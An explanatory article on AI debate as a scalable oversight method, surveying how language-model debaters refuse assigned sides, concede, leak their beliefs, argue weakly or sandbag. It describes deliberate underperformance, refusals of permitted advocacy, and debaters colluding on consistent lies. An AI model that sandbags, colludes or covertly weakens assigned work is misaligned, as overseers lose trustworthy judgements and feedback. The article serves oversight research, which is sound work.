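# AI Debaters That Argue Against Their Own Beliefs: Weak Advocacy, Concession and Sandbagging

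## How AI debate works and why it needs both sides argued in earnest

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems with more knowledge or better reasoning than the people checking their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that is too hard for people to check directly.

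AI debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train language models. People, or AI models standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. When the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, training rewards sounding correct. Debate is supposed to help by adding an equally able opponent with an incentive to point out flaws in the model's answer.

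### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original proposal as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

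Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, but a single line of argument is enough if each debater has picked the line most likely to win.

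Debate should bring out the truth if the proposal's central claim is right: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a lie gives the opponent an opening to win, so an agent that learns to win should learn not to lie. They hope for a stronger result in these settings, that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own.)

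They back the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no. In a two-step debate on a question q, Alice chooses a statement x to make H output yes, and Bob chooses a reply y to make it output no. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

that is, when there is some x that survives every possible y. Longer debates add more alternating steps. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory. That class probably extends far beyond anything H could solve, or even check, without the debaters.

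### What the argument needs from the debaters

The most important part of the formula is "every possible y". The judge sees only the reply Bob made, and takes its failure as evidence that no better reply exists. That inference is only as reliable as Bob's effort. If Bob has a fatal objection and leaves it out, a false answer wins. In the vacation case, if Bob never mentions expedited passports, the judge goes to Alaska, and the transcript looks the same as it would if expedited passports didn't exist.

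Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the end point of training, where they assume both agents use the best arguments available. They also considered making debate less adversarial by rewarding both agents when both behave honestly, but decided that this made things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the two agents could agree on consistent lies and both be rewarded.

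More recent work still makes this assumption. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument a developer might one day make for the safety of a debate-trained system. They want a version of the game in which both debaters are honest when each plays its best response to the other. Training on such a game could cap the share of bad outputs, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They say they don't yet know how to guarantee that condition.

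One can write the assumption down. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a debater the objective

U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Ψ measures some other effect of the exchange, and λ sets how much that other effect counts. Their own example is a debater that passes the judge extra information on the side while still winning. The same formula would describe a debater with an aversion to defending falsehoods. The equilibrium claim is about λ = 0. With λ large enough, a debater holding the false answer would sooner lose than argue well.

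In the one experiment in the 2018 proposal, both debaters were certain to argue in earnest because they were search algorithms. They saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one had to name the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels chosen at random, and sided with the truth 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Each debater simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, and the one defending the false digit argued as well as that search allowed. A language model that has been through training meant to make it honest may not argue for a false answer as well as it can.

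### Why experimenters hand out the sides

In the debate game as first proposed, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, the experimenter instead assigns each debater an answer to defend.

Irving and colleagues built a version of the debate game for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge does not see. Human players might both tell the truth simply because they are inclined to, leaving no debate to judge. Drawing the sides at random forces one of them to lie. If the honest player still wins against every liar, an agent trained to play the game perfectly would be honest, because lying would lose.

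The next reason concerns the baseline that debate is compared with. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested what the second debater adds by comparing debate with a one-sided protocol they named consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the correct answer and otherwise defends the wrong one. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a rater faces one expert and can't tell whether to trust it.

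The even split matters because a judge could otherwise score well just by agreeing with the consultant. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly nine times in ten, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without having supervised anything. When the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, that judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. Debate has the same baseline because one of the two debaters always has the correct answer, so the two protocols can be compared.

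Both protocols also need questions that the judge can't answer alone. Michael and colleagues took theirs from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long texts. They used its science-fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters, and kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. Each debate pitted the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had marked as genuine. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was almost no help, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

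When the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. When the debaters were GPT-4, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the protocols. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got language models to debate well in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued over questions about stories, such as what the narrator, Corrigan, makes of an Earthman who poses as an alien to get a job. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time.

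Khan and colleagues argue that both debaters should get the same instructions, whichever answer they are assigned. In real use nobody knows which answer is correct, so nobody could write a special prompt for the debater defending the wrong one. Telling a model that its answer is wrong also makes it more likely to give up.

Assigning sides has a drawback, and researchers now disagree about whether to accept it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried, but conceded that a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat. They therefore also scored open consultancy and open debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would choose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps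 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and did not require any debater to defend a position it believes is false.

### Prompting a debater and training one

The language-model studies described so far mostly used inference-only experiments. The researcher takes a trained model, prompts it to win the debate, and records what the judge decides. The verdict doesn't change the model. Some studies also use best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N arguments and another model picks the most persuasive, as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

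In debate training, the judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used one model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions, with a weaker, fixed judge. The judge cast eight votes, and if six favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. After enough rounds of this, one might expect a debater to behave as if it wanted to win.

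This difference matters for the equilibrium claim because, as the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues notes, the theory offers guarantees only for debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. A prompted model is far from that point. It still has the habits of its earlier training, which for commercial models includes a good deal of training in honesty. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this honesty training might hamper the debater arguing for the wrong answer in their experiments.

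### Keeping score

Researchers use three numbers to describe a debate experiment. The first is a debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each match twice, swapping sides the second time, and average the results. If models P and Q debate 100 questions, and the judge picks P's answer 70 times in the first round and 58 times after they swap sides, P's win rate is the average of the two rounds, 64%.

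An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns win rates against many opponents into a single measure of skill. For two debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. P's 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points over Q.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it by having a model debate a copy of itself. If P does this on the 100 questions and the judge picks the correct answer 76 times, the accuracy is 76%. One can also treat P as two players, one that always argues for the correct answer and one that always argues for the wrong one. By the same formula, the first player's rating is 200 points higher than the second's.

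Measuring judge accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, while measuring win rate and overall Elo doesn't. Khan and colleagues give another reason to tune debaters for Elo, which is that judge accuracy also rises when the debater with the wrong answer gives up. So the 200 points could come from the evidence favouring the truth, which is what debate relies on, or from P arguing worse for the wrong answer than it could have.

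### A question with one side the model rejects

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates between two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One question concerned US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The first copy had to argue that the policy restricted an existing market, which is true. The second had to argue that the policy dealt only with exploratory research, and its argument had to fit a broader falsehood, that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Carro and colleagues added this requirement because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words.

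Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years, and a model of this kind would almost certainly describe it correctly if asked. Here the model has three turns of up to 100 words to persuade a judge of the opposite. It might make the strongest possible case for the falsehood. It might also argue weakly, concede that the other side is right, decline the task, or accidentally reveal what it would have answered if asked directly.

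If a model argues less well against its own beliefs, the judge finds the truth more easily only when those beliefs are right. Nobody can check whether they are right on the questions for which people would most want a debate. It therefore matters whether models do argue less well against their beliefs, whether they ever do so on purpose, and how far a judge's verdict can be trusted if they do.

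## What it means for a model to argue against its own belief

A model can argue for a false answer without going against its own belief, because it may be wrong about which answer is true. In the debate about supersonic aviation, however, the model arguing for the false answer almost certainly did not believe it.

Suppose someone asks a model which planet is closest to Earth on average, and it answers Venus, as many people would. The correct answer is Mercury, because although Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, it spends so long on the far side of the Sun that its average distance is greater. If an experimenter tells this model to argue for Mercury, it will be arguing for the correct answer against its own belief.

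| | The model believes the answer | The model disbelieves the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | Concorde carried paying passengers | Mercury is the closest planet on average, argued by a model that thinks it is Venus |
| **The answer is false** | Venus is the closest planet on average, argued by the same model | Supersonic airliners have never existed |

Most debate experiments record whether a debater's assigned answer is correct, but not whether the debater believes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, criticize earlier work for this, including the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Those studies treat whichever debater has the answer marked wrong as the liar. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right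 one. Such a debater isn't lying, so it doesn't face the difficulty of lying that debate is supposed to rely on.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 two-choice questions correctly when asked directly, and then debates each question twice, defending the false answer once and the true answer once. When it defends the false answers, it argues against its belief 90 times and with its belief 10 times. When it defends the true answers, the numbers reverse. If the false side loses more often, only the 20 debates on questions the model gets wrong could help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the model's disbelief. An experimenter who never asked for the model's own answers can't identify those debates. A model that gets 99 questions right leaves only two of them.

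Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, so that only the model's belief distinguished one side from the other. Nobody can calculate judge accuracy on such questions, so these experiments can show whether belief affects persuasion but not whether the judge ends up closer to the truth.

### What could count as a belief

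Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but a debate experiment only needs a way to tell which of two answers a model would give if nothing pushed it toward either one.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. This is easy, and the reply can also stand in for the side the model would choose if given the choice. But the reply may reflect a rule about what to say. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives examples of good and bad replies (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinions on the matter. When a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it may joke that it is flipping an imaginary coin and that the coin has come up "yes", which an experimenter could mistake for a belief.

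Asking a question more than once removes some of the noise. Carro and colleagues asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept it only if every model stuck to its answer. But an answer can be stable and insincere. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it is a bot named Fred and should deflect if anyone asks whether it runs on GPT-4. The approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. Rewording the question would probably produce the same reply each time. An experimenter could find and remove the developer's prompt in this case, but training can build in the same evasion without a prompt.

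Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. They record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, while it reads statements known to be true or false. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations alone whether a statement is true. A probe could detect beliefs that a direct question misses. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, mention earlier work in which models failed to express knowledge that their internal states encoded.

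Probes are trained on labels that mark what is true, not what the model believes. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may therefore have found the model's beliefs, or it may have found something that usually goes along with truth, such as what most people would say. Researchers could check by trying the probe on questions the model gets wrong, like the one about Venus, and by altering the activations to see whether the model's answers change. If the answers stay the same, there seems to be little reason to call the activations a belief.

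For most debate experiments, a direct answer that stays the same when the question is reworded is probably good enough evidence of what a model believes, at least on factual questions about a text the model can see. It is much weaker evidence on political questions, where developers train models not to share any opinions they may have.

### Models with no view, or with a borrowed one

A model may have no view on some questions. If it answers "yes" in 52 of 100 tries, it disbelieves neither side, so it makes little sense to ask whether it argued against its belief. Experimenters can drop such questions, but that leaves the ones the model finds easy, and people would mostly want debates about the hard ones. Experimenters can also treat belief as a matter of degree, giving more weight to arguments against an answer the model gives 95 times in 100 than to arguments against one it gives 60 times.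 The count is only a rough guide to confidence, since a model that leans slightly towards "yes" might still say "yes" every time.

A different problem is that a model playing a character may not say what it believes. A model told to play a flat-earther will say the Earth is flat, and the natural fix is to remove the role and ask again. But a chatbot with no special instructions is arguably still playing the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, and there may be no belief underneath. This matters less for debate than it seems to, because the worry there is that the assistant's habits will interfere when the model has to argue for an answer the assistant would reject. For that purpose, the assistant's answer is the right one to record.

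The hardest case to classify is a model that comes to believe whatever it has just argued. It might disbelieve its position at the start of a debate and believe it by the end, so whether it counts as arguing against its own belief would depend on when the experimenter asked what it believed.

The closest evidence comes from Prasad and Nguyen, who ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning and gave its reasons. Since debate is zero-sum, two sensible debaters' bets should add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speech, 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their chances at 75% or more.

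Some of this confidence could be justified if a model is better than its opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. The average bet still rose, from 64.1 to 75.2. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the bets rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

That is good evidence that arguing makes models more confident of winning. It is weaker evidence that they come to believe what they argue, because a lawyer can expect to win a case without thinking the client innocent, and nobody asked these models which side of the motion was right. The timing may also have raised the bets a little, since each debater bet just after writing a new speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. A model that has played a confident advocate for three speeches may also keep playing that role when it bets.

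There is more direct evidence for people. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. This matters because people who choose a side tend to choose one they already agree with. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in the strength of its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after the debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the payment for accurate answers was raised tenfold.

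A language model might do the same, but this would be easier to study. In an inference-only experiment, any change of mind lasts only as long as the conversation, and a fresh copy will give the original answer. An experimenter can therefore ask one copy before the debate and another at the end of it, then compare their answers. A belief that shifted during debate training could stay shifted, and the only original left to ask might be a saved earlier version.

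### Whether assigned advocacy is lying

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so it matters who counts as a liar. Philosophers disagree about whether a lie has to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, soldiers ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. As a joke, he tells them the cemetery, sure that the man is somewhere else. But the man has moved there, and the soldiers find him. Alex Wiegmann defends the subjective view, on which the prisoner lied because he said what he believed to be false. John Turri defends the objective view, on which the prisoner tried to lie but failed because what he said was true.

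In debate, the two views disagree only about the model that argues for Mercury while believing in Venus, which is lying on the subjective view but not on the objective one. On both views, the model that denies Concorde is lying and the model that sincerely argues for Venus is not. Carro and colleagues say that testing the premise of debate properly requires the subjective view. That seems right if lying is hard because of something inside the debater, such as a trained reluctance to say what it disbelieves. If lying is hard because false claims have more flaws for an opponent to find, then the truth of the answer matters and the debater's belief doesn't.

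All of this assumes that the debater is asserting something. An actor who says "I killed the king" isn't lying, and most people would say the same of a student arguing a side assigned by a debating coach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, draws the line in about the same place. Its honesty standard rules out even white lies, but it covers only sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which both parties know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views, so Claude can write a persuasive essay, list counterarguments or play a role on those terms without lying.

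The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats this kind of speech as one of a few narrow exceptions to his rule against lying. He groups it with the board game Diplomacy, whose players have agreed that what they tell each other may be false.

OpenAI's rule depends more on what someone has asked for. In the October 2025 Model Spec, "Do not lie" is a default that explicit instructions can override but a hint can't. OpenAI doesn't count inventing unemployment figures for a satirical article as lying, because the user can't reasonably expect them to be true. The company also wanted its models to argue for almost any point of view on request, and its examples include arguing that buildings should be limited to three storeys and that Stalin was a good leader.

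OpenAI has since replaced that text with a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess one from what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

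An ordinary debate experiment seems to pass both companies' tests, because the prompt explicitly tells the debater which side to argue and the judge knows that the experimenter assigned the answers. Some cases are harder. A debater that invents a quotation relies on the judge believing it is real, even if the judge knows that the rest of the argument is advocacy. In open debate, where the debater chooses its answer, the judge has some reason to take that answer as its sincere view. Someone who reads only the verdict may not know that any debater was arguing an assigned side.

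So a model that followed these rules would have little reason, on grounds of honesty, to refuse an assigned side or argue it badly. Real models may not behave this way. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns its models don't yet fully match the Spec. Honesty training might teach a model to avoid writing falsehoods without teaching it the exception for advocacy.

A model can follow these rules well and still spoil a debate. Anthropic allows Claude to note that a persuasive essay may not reflect its own view. OpenAI's approved argument for Stalin opens with a reminder that his regime caused millions of deaths. Such statements are considerate in an essay for an ordinary user, but in a debate they reveal to the judge which answer the model believes.

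### Telling the five behaviours apart

A debater arguing for a claim it doesn't believe can fail in several ways, and some take much more evidence to identify than others. The model arguing that supersonic airliners never existed could fail in any of these ways.

| Behaviour | What it might look like | What an observer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to argue that supersonic airliners never existed | The transcript |
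| Concession | It makes its case, then admits that its opponent is right about Concorde | The transcript |
| Leak | It keeps writing "the position I have been given" | Readers who can infer the believed side from the output, without relying on their own knowledge of the answer |
| Weak advocacy | It makes a thin case and leaves out its best argument | A more persuasive case for the same side that the same model can produce |
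| Sandbagging | It makes the same thin case on purpose | A more persuasive case from the same model, and evidence that it held back deliberately |

Good debaters often grant a minor point to look reasonable, so an observer should count a concession only when the model gives up the answer it was defending. Even then, the model may have believed that answer at first and been persuaded by its opponent. Only an answer collected before the debate can show whether it did. A model that responds with a balanced essay has declined to argue its side, even if it doesn't say so.

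Leaks are harder to establish because the reader may already know the answer. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can guess which side Claude Opus 4.5 believes without reading the debate. A fairer test would have two models argue for Mercury, one that believes the answer is Mercury and one that believes it is Venus, and ask readers which is which. If readers do better than chance over many pairs, something in the text reveals what the models believe, provided the models don't also differ in ability or style. A leak needn't make the argument worse, since a model could write an excellent case for Mercury and still reveal its disbelief with one "supposedly".

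A reader can't identify weak advocacy from a single transcript. A model told to argue that supersonic airliners never existed might produce only a thin case even when doing its best, because the airliners did exist. To show that the model could have done better, an experimenter has to get a better case out of it, perhaps by sampling many drafts and picking the most persuasive, or by changing the prompt. A strong case from a more capable model shows only that the evidence allowed one. If every attempt fails, the model may have reached its limit, or the experimenter may not have found the right way to ask.

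Calling a weak argument sandbagging also requires evidence that the model weakened it on purpose. Anthropic's guidance for Claude describes the deceptive kind of sandbagging as deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the best the model can do. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to be open about holding back, as a "transparent conscientious objector" would be. Under this guidance, Claude may openly refuse to argue a position but may not secretly argue it badly.

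The most direct evidence that a model is arguing badly on purpose would be private reasoning in which it plans to do so. This would not be conclusive alone, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. When Prasad and Nguyen's debaters gave a numerical estimate of their chances in their private notes, the estimate was inconsistent with the bet they then placed in 9.4% of cases in the main experiment and 20.4% when the opponent could see the bets.

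An experimenter can also change what the model stands to gain by arguing badly. Suppose its case against supersonic airliners improves sharply once the prompt explains that the judge already knows about Concorde and that nobody can be misled. The model had the ability all along. It may have been protecting the judge on purpose, or it may have learned in training to argue badly for falsehoods whenever someone might believe them. The trained habit would be a much less likely explanation if the model's reasoning spelled out a plan to leave certain points out and its argument then left out exactly those points.

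## Debaters that concede, refuse or reveal their view

The appendices to the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues give the fullest account of debaters giving up. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and other models that developers have long since replaced, but the trouble Khan and colleagues had with them explains much about how researchers choose debate questions and word their prompts.

Before settling on stories, they tried debate on standard tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. They also advise against using AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On material like this, a debater assigned the wrong answer often conceded. Sometimes it slipped an error into the solution to reach its assigned answer, then pointed the error out.

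Suppose a train covers 60 kilometres in 90 minutes, so its speed is 40 kilometres an hour, but a debater has to argue that it is 45. No correct working gives 45. The debater could get there by treating 90 minutes as 80, but it might then lose the debate by remarking that it had rounded the time down.

Khan and colleagues couldn't fix this with prompts. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on speeches by winning human debaters, but the resulting model argued unconvincingly and couldn't follow complicated instructions.

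They recommend the QuALITY stories instead, partly because debaters rarely undermine their own case when arguing about them. A long story contains many lines that a debater can quote out of context to support a wrong answer. Using the most tempting wrong answer for each question also helps, because the story usually has more material that seems to favour it.

QuALITY is one of the most widely used test beds for debate partly because debaters rarely concede on it. Its low concession rate is therefore weak evidence of how often models would concede on mathematics or science questions. Some concessions still occurred on QuALITY, and they spread to another 3% of the questions when Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt. The side with the wrong answer conceded far more often, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

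### Why the prompt doesn't tell a debater that its side is wrong

Khan and colleagues, who knew the correct answers, gave the debater on the wrong side a special prompt with advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, mainly because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

This was one reason they settled on identical prompts. If a debater gave up every time it learned that its answer was wrong, the judge would always be right, but the method would be useless on a question whose answer nobody knew.

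Different prompts might also produce small differences in style, which a judge could learn to recognise without following the argument. In debate training, two copies of a model compete for the same reward, so Khan and colleagues think they should get the same instructions.

These are good reasons, but an identical prompt only withholds the experimenter's knowledge of the right answer. A capable model that has just read the story will usually work out which answer is right and recognize that it has to argue for the other one.

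### Instructions against conceding

Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded even when explicitly told not to. The problem was worse with critique-and-refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft speech and the debater rewrites it. The critic had read the story, and its critiques could require improvements that a debater on the wrong side had no way to make, which made the debater more likely to concede.

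Khan and colleagues made several changes that helped. They repeated the assigned answer when they asked the debater for a rewrite, and let it ignore any criticism that would damage its case. They told the critic to help build a case without quotations if the story had none to use. For Claude 2.1, they also inserted a message in which the model appeared to have already confirmed which answer it would defend.

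Best-of-N sampling probably hid some of the remaining failures. The 16 candidate speeches from the debater on the wrong side varied more in persuasiveness than its opponent's, and the selection step discarded the poor ones. A speech that concedes would rate badly, so judges probably saw fewer concessions than the model wrote.

Human debaters can also be tempted to give up. Michael and colleagues gave their human judges a small penalty for every extra round to keep debates short. They didn't penalize the debaters, because they feared that a debater who expected to lose would then argue badly to lose sooner.

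Later prompts give the debater a reason to try. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) ran debates on grade-school mathematics, where Khan and colleagues had struggled. They told each debater that it was helping to evaluate other models, that its opponent would also be doing its best, and that without full effort "the entire experiment will be invalidated". A model trained to be helpful and honest might accept this more readily than a bare prohibition, since it makes arguing for a wrong answer part of honest work.

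They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each problem in advance. Even so, they warn that their results depend on current models being able to simulate untruthful behaviour "reasonably well".

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues forbid the debater to concede or abandon its statement, and they repeat this instruction when they ask for a speech. They also require each debater to keep to one general stance, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge".

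The supersonic aviation question shows the purpose of this restriction, because its false statement, about exploratory research, is close to the truth. The US government did fund a supersonic airliner, which Boeing was developing, until Congress cut off the money in 1971. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Two truthful debaters could each recount part of this history without contradicting each other, leaving the judge with two wordings of the same account. Requiring the second debater to deny that supersonic aircraft ever existed prevents this.

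Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave debaters nearly the opposite advice, telling them to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make the assigned answer right. This gives a truthful model something it can say without lying, but the debaters may end up answering two different questions. Carro and colleagues' rule keeps them on the same question but makes one of them defend a larger and more obvious falsehood. A debater that struggles to argue against its beliefs would probably struggle more under this rule.

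Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have rarely conceded openly under these instructions. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. If the debater assigned the false statement had often conceded, the second figure should have been much higher.

### How a leak reaches the judge

A debater can follow all of these instructions and still reveal what it believes. This can affect a verdict only if the model writes or behaves differently when it disbelieves its side, the judge can still see the difference after any filtering by the experimenter, and the judge takes it, correctly or not, as a sign that the debater doubts its own case.

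How much a sign should move the judge depends on how often it appears on each side:

odds after = odds before × (rate when disbelieving ÷ rate when believing),

where the odds are those that the debater disbelieves its answer. Suppose each debater gives one speech, and only one of the two believes its answer. A certain phrase appears in 6% of speeches for a disbelieved answer and 2% of speeches for a believed one. A judge who sees it from only one debater should put the odds at about three to one that this debater disbelieves its case. But that happens in only about 8% of debates. A judge who otherwise guessed would identify the disbelieved side about 52% of the time. A leak has to be common, or nearly unmistakable, to matter much.

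Hedging is the most obvious candidate. A debater that writes "to be fair" or "it could be argued" sounds less sure, and a judge may mark it down. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how counterarguments change models' answers, includes word lists for hedging and capitulation that a debate researcher could use to count such phrases. The study doesn't concern assigned sides, and its lists are crude. The hedging list includes "but" and "while", which are common in rebuttals, and the matching method would also count the "but" in "attribute". A researcher would need to compare the same model's speeches for and against the same answer, and even then some of the difference in hedging might come from the evidence.

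Failing to rebut the opponent is more damaging. If the opponent quotes a passage that seems to settle the question, a debater that finds it convincing may change the subject instead of responding. Judges tend to treat this as a loss, and some experimenters warn debaters about it. Prasad and Nguyen told theirs that the judge would penalise new arguments that ignored the opponent's points.

But debaters with the right answer also fail to reply. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. The debater with the right answer hadn't responded adequately to its opponent in 26% of them, and had chosen its quotations poorly in 67%. Michael and colleagues similarly found that human debaters with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the judges' mistakes. These figures cover only debates that misled the judge, so they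 don't measure how often each side fails to reply, but they do show that a judge who took a missing reply as a sign of disbelief would sometimes be badly wrong.

A debater's choice of evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that the judge would rank specific statistics and named examples highest and general examples lowest. A model would have to use general examples, and lose marks, if it was unwilling to invent a statistic for a false claim or if it sincerely believed the claim but had nothing specific to cite. The judge can therefore infer from vague evidence that an answer is weak without learning whether the debater believes it.

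The way an experiment is run can also reveal which debater is defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues noticed that human debaters often took longer to write when defending the wrong answer, so they showed the judge each pair of speeches only after both had arrived. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters revising their speeches sometimes mentioned the critique they had received, and that the debater with the wrong answer did this more often. They told debaters to avoid the phrase "The critique suggests" and rejected drafts containing the word "critique".

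Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues took a similar precaution with their prepared solutions. They told the model writing the wrong solution to remove anything that would make the solution stand out, such as extra information in brackets. They also told the model not to skip the step containing the mistake, because an observant judge might notice the gap without understanding the mathematics.

A refusal also leaks information if the judge sees it. When one debater declines to argue and the other makes a full case, the judge will probably side with the one that argued. Experimenters can hide a refusal, but not always its effects. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise a speech, so Khan and colleagues used the unrevised draft. The judge saw no sign of the refusal, but the speech may have been weaker.

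Judges can also learn signs that nobody has described. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate to help them improve, so a judge might come to recognise how a debater writes when defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues gave this feedback only during training, on easier questions about a different kind of text, so their judges had less chance to learn such signs.

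Carro and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct measurement. They paired arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one for the side it believed and one for the side it didn't. GPT-5-chat compared the two without being told which model had written them or what that model believed. When arguing against their beliefs, models tended to attack the opponent more and cite more evidence and examples.

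One would expect the reverse from a timid debater that hedges. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie, though they doubt how far it applies to AI. Because the pairs share a model and a question, differences in ability can't explain the pattern. But the pattern is a difference in averages, and nobody asked the evaluator to guess which side the model believed. An ordinary judge sees two debaters arguing for different answers, and arguing for one of them may simply require more attacks. The result shows that a usable sign might exist, but it doesn't show that judges notice it.

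### Refusing because a claim is harmful or because it is false

A debater might refuse a side because arguing for it could hurt someone or because the claim is false, and the two kinds of refusal can look identical. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues included a question about mirror organisms, hypothetical living things built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. The true statement was that experts fear an ecological disaster, and the false one was that they see no reason to worry. A model might decline to argue for the false statement because it is false or because it could reassure people about a real danger.

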